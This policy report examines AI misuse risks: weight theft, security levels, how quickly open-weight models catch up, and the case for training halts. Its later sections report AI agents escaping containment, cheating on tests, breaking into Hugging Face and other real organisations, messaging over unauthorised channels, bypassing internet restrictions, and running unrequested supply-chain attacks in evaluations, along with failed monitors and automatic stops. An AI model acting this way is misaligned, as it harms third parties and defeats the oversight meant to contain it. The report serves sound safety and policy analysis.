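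At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. Alper describes the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report published in French. Khanna warned that if they had stolen weights, China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click, and a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

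### Stolen weights and unauthorised access

Confirmed losses of weights are rare. By 2024, RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, where one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be retrieved. The certain case appears to be a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023, and the other a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. RAND does not attribute either leak to a foreign state. Alper also reports few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained far more about Chinese companies training models on the outputs of American ones, which doesn't require stealing weights.

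In the best-known security failure of 2026, members of a private forum gained the use of Mythos Preview but, as far as anyone has reported, not its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reports that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. The members used the model where it was running, although the headline calls this a leak. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic could still shut such users out and read any records of their requests, but it could do neither to someone with a copy of the weights.

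| Incident | What outsiders obtained | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta language model, 2023 | Weights | Nothing about copies already made |
| Mistral model, January 2024 | Weights | Nothing about copies already made |
| Mythos details, before the announcement | Information from a database left open to the public | Close the database |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | End the access and keep the weights |

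David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if members of a random online forum could get access to Mythos, then China had already done so. He may be right about access, since he estimates that thousands of people at the partner companies could use the model. But he offered no evidence of a Chinese breach, and a weak point in a contractor's system shows little about how well Anthropic protects the weights.

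The small number of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, however, because the best thieves avoid notice. RAND reports that most long-running intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states.

Suppose five companies each faced a 2% monthly risk of theft for two years. If every theft became public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 9%, so two years without news would be a good reason to doubt the 2% figure. If only one theft in five became public, that chance would be about 62%, and the lack of news would be very little evidence against the figure.

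### Training only behind adequate security

One option between an automatic halt and unrestricted training is to bar developers from training a model above a stated capability until their security reaches a stated level. METR makes a similar recommendation, that developers prioritise securing their weights before they build even more powerful models and avoid building models that their protections cannot safely handle. G42's policy already requires the company to pause development when it can't secure a model well enough.

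Suppose two companies both expect their next models to be able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but one has reached SL4 and the other SL2. A halt based on misuse capability alone would stop both, although the first company could keep its weights from almost any thief. The conditional rule would stop only the second company, which could resume training once it had improved its security.

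The rule also gives companies a reason to protect the models they already have. A company that wants to train its next model must first secure its storage, which also reduces the risk that its existing weights will be stolen. Under an unconditional halt, better security wouldn't let the company train a new model, so the company may have less motive to spend on it.

The earlier figures can show how the order of work affects expected harm, assuming the better security takes six months to build and counting only the first theft. If the company trains the successor straight away and improves security in the meantime, the expected harm over the year is about 0.42. If it waits for the security before training, the expected harm is about 0.19. That is slightly less than the 0.22 from halting all year without better security, and the company has its new model after six months.

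To apply the rule in time, a developer has to predict a model's capabilities before training it. METR therefore asks for earlier tests and better forecasts. If a forecast is too low, the developer will create dangerous weights behind weak defences, just as it would without the rule. Tests during training can catch some of these mistakes, but the partly trained model's weights may already be worth stealing by the time a test gives a warning.

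The length of the wait depends mostly on which security level the rule requires. Requiring SL3 might delay the leading developers only briefly, if the guess about their progress is right. Requiring SL5 would stop them until at least 2028 on the Task Force's timetable, so it would have much the same effect as a halt. RAND deliberately does not say which level a given model needs.

Thiergart and colleagues say a main use for SL5 is protecting a company close to fully automating AI research, but they leave each company to decide which of its models need that protection. This example suggests that the strongest case for waiting for SL5 comes from automating AI research, which is usually a loss-of-control trigger. For a model whose only dangerous ability is helping amateurs with biology, SL3 or SL4 may be enough.

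The rule has little effect when a developer intends to publish the weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter post, notes that most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders are open-weight. For these models, only a decision not to publish, or not to train, would keep the capability from people who would misuse it.

### Claiming the level too soon

A developer has strong reasons to declare its security good enough before it is. Every month of waiting gives competitors time to catch up, and stronger security can slow the work itself. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the companies' security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development. That is sensible for most measures, but RAND warns that the higher security levels require real sacrifices of productivity and convenience. RAND's experts also disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that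 require the largest sacrifices, so a company could easily find a respected expert to say that it didn't need them.

The levels can be read generously. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The Task Force's draft is more precise, but it would let the company's chief security officer or the site's manager approve the secure facility, so the approver could be an employee of the company that wants to start training.

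Mistakes in securing weights are also harder to discover than mistakes in safeguards. When a filter fails, a researcher or customer may report it within days, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A spy who copies the weights won't report the theft, so a company could believe for years that it had met the security standard. Its staff may have honestly claimed so after installing every measure on the list but overlooking one old copy on another server.

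Outside testers could reduce these problems by trying to steal the weights. RAND includes well-funded attacks by an elite external team from SL3 upwards, and at SL4 it adds manual and automated attempts to remove the weights. A regulator could allow a training run to start only after such a team had tried and failed to steal weights. As with covert tests of safeguards, one failed attempt would be only weak evidence that a state with a thousand specialists would also fail.

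The public would probably learn only whether the company had passed the tests. METR wants developers to be open about how they decide to train stronger models, but it accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. A detailed report on a company's defences would help thieves. The regulator would also have to repeat the tests, because attackers keep improving. A company that met SL4 when it began a training run might no longer meet it a year later, when it would be storing both the old model and the new one.

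## Whether the spread of capabilities to other developers calls for a training halt

Even if no user got past a company's safeguards and no one stole its model's weights, other developers would still reach the same capability later, and some of them publish their weights. The lag between the leading developer reaching a capability and another developer reaching it therefore caps how long any deployment limit can work.

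In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave access only to vetted partners. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete software exploits on its own, and that it was released without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability.

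### How a capability spreads

A follower with chips, data and skilled staff can do its own research, and it learns from the leader's announcement that the goal is achievable. The leader can't take those resources away by restricting its own model or halting its own training.

Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. MIRI's threefold estimate is near the middle of this range.

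Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines test results into a Capabilities Index, which allows a rough check with newer data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, scores about 145 and took an estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴. GLM-4.7 scored slightly higher with less than a seventh of the computation. The comparison probably overstates the gain from better methods, because the scores have wide margins of error and GLM-4.7 may have learned from other companies' models.

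Cheaper training also helps the leading developer. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that when training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford an existing capability, and the richest can train more capable models. The leader therefore tends to reach a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later at lower cost.

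Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the stronger model's ability. A deployment limit slows distillation directly, because nobody can collect answers from a model they can't use. Safeguards on a public model also help, since a model that refuses to write attack code produces none for the copier to train on. This might explain why a joint evaluation in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

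GLM-5.3 is some evidence that developers behind the frontier can gain such capabilities without copying the restricted model. Mythos Preview was never open to the public, and its public relative, Fable 5, was released only in June, with heavy filters on cyber requests. Z.ai could still have copied general programming skills from less restricted models.

Followers also learn training methods from papers, leaks and staff who change jobs. Restricting a finished model doesn't prevent this, and a training halt by the leader reduces the supply of new methods only if the leader also stops the research that produces them. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) suggests considering limits on publishing algorithms that make training much more efficient.

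| Route | Deployment limit by the leader | Halt by the leader | Halt binding everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | No effect | Little effect | Stops large training runs |
| Cheaper training | No effect | Slows it if the leader also stops research on methods | Slows it if the agreement covers research and chips |
| Distillation | Slows copying of the restricted model | No better models to copy; existing ones remain | Stops it only if the halt covers smaller runs |
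| Published or leaked methods | No effect | Fewer new methods | Fewer new methods, and no large runs to use them in |

Smaller runs matter because a developer can add dangerous skills to a model it already has. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese companies fine-tuning their open-weight models to make them better at cyber tasks. An agreement that covered only pretraining would allow this to continue. MIRI's proposal sets a lower limit for further training of an existing model than for training a new one, which would cover some of this fine-tuning.

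### How long followers take

Estimates of the lag depend on the field and the test. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

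Cyber skills have to be measured separately. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

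The institute also had the models attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack active defenders.

| Measurement | Field | Lag of open-weight models |
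|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The last row does not show that the lag grew again after July, because Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index and AISI used its own tasks. Estimates of the lag vary a lot even for a single model. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the ExploitBench test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That suggests a lag of little more than four months.

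The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multistage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had first seen this pattern of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. By that comparison, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind.

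The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's figure of four months could be closer to eight. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because companies that host open models for these tests sometimes run degraded versions.

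Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, so success at that task is weaker evidence that it can find new flaws. But Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser, so memory can't explain all of its ability.

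These comparisons also use release dates, which don't reliably show when each developer first had the capability. Anthropic, for example, had used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. If leading developers withhold their best models for longer, the measured lag between them and other developers will shrink even if the others don't get any faster.

### If American developers stopped first

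AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered.

These two figures imply how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. If China takes twelve months to close a six-month lead, its developers are working at half their present pace. The pace would fall to a third with a four-month lead and to two-thirds with an eight-month lead. The estimate therefore assumes that between a third and two-thirds of China's present pace depends on continuing American advances. AI Futures Project does not measure that share in its proposal, so the twelve-month figure should be treated as an informed guess.

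The estimate covers every American developer. If Anthropic halted alone, followers could keep learning from OpenAI and Google, and dangerous capabilities would spread almost as fast.

A halt might also have less effect than the estimate assumes if existing models stay on the market. Chinese companies could keep distilling those models until they had copied most of what they could. This would be easiest under AI Futures Project's first option, which could reserve all computing power for outside users.

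### Three cases on one timeline

Suppose American developers reach a dangerous capability at month 0, six months before a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. If we measure capability in months of progress at today's pace and set the American model's level at month 0 to zero, the best open-weight model starts at −6.

In the first case, American developers restrict access but keep training, and the follower stays as far behind as before. In the second, they halt training and the follower continues at half its old pace. In the third, everyone halts training. Each cell gives the best American model first and the best open-weight model second.

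| Month | Limited release | American halt | Joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / −6 | 0 / −6 | 0 / −6 |
| 6 | +6 / 0 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −6 |
| 12 | +12 / +6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −6 |
| 24 | +24 / +18 | 0 / +6 | 0 / −6 |

Halting has a real benefit even for someone who cares only about misuse. With limited release, the public gets the dangerous capability at month 6. An American halt delays that to month 12, and a joint halt delays it until some time after the halt ends. The American halt also leaves attackers with weaker tools for as long as the follower progresses more slowly on its own. At month 24, the best open-weight model is twelve months of progress behind where it would have been with limited release.

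With limited release, however, defenders always have a model six months ahead of anything an attacker can download. Under the American halt, that lead disappears by month 12, and afterwards the follower has the strongest model. AI Futures Project would have American developers speed up again before China became dominant, so it expects a domestic halt to gain at most a year or so, compared with years and potentially decades for an international agreement. The project's main aim is to reduce existential risk, and it mentions the extra time to build safeguards against misuse only as a further reason.

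The table probably makes limited release look slightly worse than it is. Withholding the best models also keeps other developers from distilling them, so the follower might fall more than six months behind. But AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't separate distillation from published and stolen methods, so we can't use it to work out how much the follower would slow down.

The timing of a halt also matters. Suppose American developers halt two months before they reach the capability. The follower then has eight months of progress left to make, which takes sixteen months at half pace. Without the halt, it would have reached the capability in eight months. The early halt gives society twice as long to prepare, but defenders must prepare with weaker models, because they get no model with the capability until everyone else does.

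### The follower problem in joint halts

A joint halt prevents spread only if it stops developers who are behind before they reach the capability, and many proposed rules don't do this. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, each company promised to act when its own model crossed its own threshold.

Suppose five developers would reach a dangerous capability in months 0, 5, 7, 10 and 14, and they agree that each will stop training once its own model meets the trigger. By month 14, all five have a model with the capability, each on the same date as it would have without the agreement. The agreement has kept them from training anything more dangerous, which may be valuable, but it has not slowed the spread. There are now five sets of weights to steal, and any of the developers could publish its model.

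To slow the spread, an agreement would have to stop the other four developers in month 0, when none of their models has the capability. *Coordinated Pausing* comes closest, because it would make other developers pause related work when one company's model fails a test. A fixed cap can also stop them, without waiting for a failed test. Unless the developer can guarantee safety, PauseAI would forbid training any model that uses more than 10²⁵ operations, has more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or is expected to exceed GPT-4.

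PauseAI's computing limit of 10²⁵ operations is already too loose. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took less than half that much computing to train, yet both score about 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 on its index. MIRI's lower cap would have stopped both, but PauseAI's proposal would have stopped them only if someone had forecast that they would exceed GPT-4.

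Followers would have reason to object to such a halt. The leader would keep its stronger model, while they would have to stop with weaker ones and perhaps stay behind for years, though they had built nothing dangerous. Drafters could offer followers supervised use of the leader's model, especially for defence, but a government that feared the leader might not want to depend on it.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* makes a similar objection by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty began with five recognised nuclear states, and four more countries have since built the bomb, which the article treats as failure. But four countries in more than half a century is very slow compared with a lag of a few months, and a halt that slowed the spread of AI capabilities that much would give defenders a long time to prepare. The comparison is also weak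 because a published model, unlike a bomb, can be copied at almost no cost.

### What defenders can do with the lag

Supporters of limited release can accept that a capability will spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), policy researcher Helen Toner argues that society should use the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare. AISI also describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

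*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides such preparations into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, the police could shut down the attackers, the hospital could repair its software, and backups could get it running again. Only repairing the software depends on finding flaws before the attacker does, so defenders could also use the lag to make successful attacks less damaging.

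The buffer helps only people who know about the capability and can act on it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe complains that restricting Mythos denied defenders the most advanced model just as attackers gained open-weight models they could run unobserved. He expects an illegal market to emerge for hosting such models for criminals.

His objection is strongest against a narrow, long-running programme. If 200 organisations have the best model and a hundred thousand others can't use it, most defenders spend the buffer period waiting for access. A developer could respond by widening vetted access as the expected release of an equivalent open-weight model approaches, because by then a very strict limit protects little and still holds defenders back.

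### Whether a few months are enough for software

A browser maker can repair a larger share of its dangerous flaws in six months than a power company can. Suppose, for illustration, that organisations with good update systems repair half of their remaining dangerous flaws every two months, while those with old equipment take a year to repair half.

| Time before attackers have the capability | Flaws left, fast organisations | Flaws left, slow organisations |
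|---|---|---|
| 6 months (limited release) | 12.5% | 71% |
| 12 months (American halt) | 1.6% | 50% |
| 5 years (joint halt) | Almost none | 3% |

The fast organisations do fairly well with limited release. The slow ones are still badly exposed after an American halt, and only a joint halt lasting years gives them enough time. Even the last row is optimistic, because new software would add new flaws in the meantime. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, from the British think tank BISI, similarly says that Project Glasswing gains time but reports Anthropic's own view that securing critical infrastructure may take years.

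After a flaw is found and repaired, users still need to install the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an attacker could do between a repair's publication and its arrival on users' computers, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes repairs to Firefox's code before it ships the updated browser. GLM-5.3 used those repairs to identify the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions, for roughly $1,000 each. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious page.

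Anthropic had already found the same weakness with a closed model, Mythos Preview. The model built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and another 8 from 21 Windows kernel patches, without access to the Windows source code.

When defenders use their head start to publish repairs, attackers can study those repairs to learn where the flaws are. If attackers already have a capable model, a large repair campaign could briefly increase the danger to people who update late. Software makers can reduce this risk by shipping repairs faster and, where possible, publishing the code for a repair only when the update is ready. Those changes don't require anyone to halt training, and six months may be enough for a large company to make them.

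A training halt would come too late to stop the spread of cyber skills at the level of GLM-5.3, because the model's weights are already public. Attackers were using less capable open tools before the weights were released. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A halt could still keep stronger models from becoming public while slow organisations caught up.

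### Whether a few months are enough for biology

The lag measured for cyber capabilities can't be assumed to hold for biology. AISI warns that its results support no inference about other capabilities, and general indices like Epoch AI's don't measure whether a model helps anyone make a pathogen. Mid-2025 models gave novices no measurable help with the full laboratory sequence, so even frontier models may not yet have been able to give amateurs dangerous help. A later model could provide that help, and an open-weight equivalent might follow within the year.

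Biological defence is slower than software repair. The first emergency authorisations of a fully tested covid-19 vaccine came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and the developers knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders who learn that a model can help with many pathogens don't know which one to prepare for. They would need general protection such as better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and systems that detect new outbreaks, and a country can't put those in place in six months.

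Some measures could be ready sooner. A government that already had the law and the software could, within months, require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. This would mostly stop people who have to buy the DNA. A few months' notice would therefore help make weapons harder to build, but it is far too short to make the public safe from them.

A joint halt looks more attractive here than for software, because defenders need years, but it is also less certain to succeed. If Scher and colleagues are right that defence may remain infeasible, the extra years would only postpone the danger. People who accept that view have more reason to permanently keep the weights of such models private, whether or not training stops.

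### Limits on publishing weights

Deployment limits usually restrict the leader's model, but governments could apply them to followers by restricting who may publish weights. A follower could still train a model and sell access to it, but would have to keep the weights on its own machines and apply safeguards. If the follower waited a year between offering the model and publishing the weights, the public would get unrestricted use of the capability at month 18 of the earlier timeline, six months later than under the American halt.

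Z.ai has already accepted a short delay. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks is long enough to warn some software makers about serious flaws, but too short for most repairs to reach users. The public then got a model without meaningful safeguards.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a graded system in which evidence about a model's risks determines how openly its developer may release it. The paper found no commonly adopted standard for such decisions, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Licences are a poor substitute because developers can rarely enforce them. For instance, Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

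A deployment limit fails if even one developer publishes its model's weights. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous capability, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping its weights private. The chance that all five keep them private is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and it falls as more developers reach the capability. A voluntary standard would therefore have to persuade almost every developer.

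A binding agreement not to publish weights would be easier to monitor than most deployment limits, because publication is visible and inspectors wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations. But they would discover a violation only after people had started downloading the model, so the penalties would have to be severe enough that no developer would risk publishing. The agreement also wouldn't address stolen weights.

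It would also take away benefits. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer and can adapt them for particular tasks. They are also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models in AISI's comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help defenders as well as attackers, and Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. A limit that applied only to models that meet a misuse trigger would not affect most open-weight models.

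China would have to take part, since most of the leading open-weight models come from there. Its government might find this easier to accept than a joint halt, because its companies could keep training and try to overtake the leader. But their models would lose much of their appeal to foreign customers, who may not want to send their data to servers in China.

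## Where weapons and cyber dangers arise before release

Deployment limits, secure storage and rules on publishing weights keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. They are not enough if the model can do the same harm without anyone misusing it. In 2026, models from two companies broke into outside organisations' computers during hacking tests, although nobody had chosen those organisations as targets. Harm from biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, still requires a person and a laboratory.

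### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It ran many copies of them as agents, programs that work through a long task on their own, in closed environments that were supposed to have no internet access. To see what the models could do, it left off many of the safeguards it applies for customers.

The agents escaped and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, eventually reaching dozens of servers and obtaining limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to METR's figures in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Over the following week, agents also took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.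 OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring also checked how they had found them, so they kept looking for more information. OpenAI's scoring didn't check this, and the break-in gained them nothing.

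Some agents judged the break-in unethical and refused to join. Their refusals made little difference because hundreds of other agents carried on.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so restricting outside users would not have prevented the break-in. The behaviour had also begun during training, when agents first left unauthorised messages on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious it was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

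OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what is known about May and June, when the behaviour developed, therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

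### Anthropic's breaches during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. The six runs affected three organisations, one of them four times, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model not intended for general release.

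Anthropic had asked the models to attack practice targets, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that ran the tests, left the environment connected to the internet, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains. This case is weaker evidence of a tendency to misbehave than the Hugging Face incident, because a model told to hack a practice target might not realise that it has reached a real company. But it shows how easily an ordinary human mistake can lead a model with hacking skills to cause harm.

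Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that carried out 100,000 similar runs under the same conditions would expect about four breaches. Harm that is very unlikely in a single test can become likely when companies test and train at this scale.

Government testers had the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its own cyber tests, including attacks on real people and organisations, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knew of no real-world harm. A cyber trigger depends on tests like these, which can themselves put people at risk.

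Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then halted cyber tests by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls this a temporary halt in AI training, which makes the pause sound broader than it was.

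### Skill and the disposition to use it

A model that can help a criminal hack into a company also has the skill to do so itself during training or testing. It would have to be disposed to use that skill unasked, whereas in misuse the criminal supplies the intention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) requires protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and the second requirement applies during internal development as well as after release.

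A model's disposition can cause trouble even when its task has nothing to do with hacking. In July, OpenAI described an unreleased model that kept looking for ways to act outside its closed environment when it met an obstacle, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. It did this, for example, in a test of training a small language model in as few steps as possible.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

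These figures count completed attacks, so they combine disposition with skill:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Two invented cases show how different the explanations could be.

| | Sol attempts × succeeds | Astra attempts × succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is more skilled | 42% × 15% = 6.3% | 36.5% × 80% = 29.2% |
| Astra is more inclined to attack | 7.9% × 80% = 6.3% | 36.5% × 80% = 29.2% |

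In the first case, Astra is slightly less likely than Sol to attempt an attack but much better at carrying one out. We can't tell from the completion rates alone which case is closer to the truth, but the danger to the owners of the attacked software is the same either way.

OpenAI's own test measured disposition more directly because it counted attempts. OpenAI started from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts such claims with the independent evaluations in Astra's system card, where the model attempted simulated attacks and created fake identities.

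Both results can be correct. OpenAI designed its test around the Hugging Face incident, and had meanwhile been training its models against the behaviours that contributed to it. Astra may have learned to behave well in similar situations but not in the institute's simulation. A good result on one such test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on an unfamiliar one.

The institute ran the test with the classifiers off, so its result is more relevant to internal development, where models often run with fewer protections. The test didn't measure what customers could expect from the released product.

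Adding those protections can help a great deal. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if 56% of unprotected agents would attack, and the protections reduced that by a factor of 100, a company running 1,200 agents would still expect about seven to try. Successful agents might also share their discoveries with the others.

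### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure version of this setup. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI did not report stopping pretraining.

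Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but its hacking ability was a separate reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development after a 7 August warning that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August many Astra workloads had still not moved to more secure environments, and OpenAI gave priority to those for safety and alignment. In September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

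The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. While trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, an internal model in training got around a restriction on internet access to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause such activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

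OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. Early coverage differed about the reason. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites, while TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cited OpenAI's report on the 20 September escape. The pause began on the day of the escape, which fits TechSpot's account.

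| What stopped | How long | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks in summer | Failed containment and misaligned behaviour in July; Astra's possible cyber capability |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Security of the training environment; stronger evidence of alignment |
| Some Astra training and tests | Until OpenAI moved each to a secure environment | Astra's cyber capability |
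| Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Failed containment of a model acting outside its task |

Cyber capability thus contributed directly to the summer measures. In September, the direct cause was failed containment, and the model's skill mattered because it allowed the model to exploit the failure. Alignment was a factor both times, since well-behaved models would have stayed within their tasks even with a gap in the barrier.

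### Whether the pauses support a training halt

Halting only training from July would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had already trained the model and was testing it. The company also had to stop running the model, and it locked away the weights. Halting training in May, when the unauthorised communication first appeared, might have prevented the break-in, but so might better monitoring or closer attention to the warnings.

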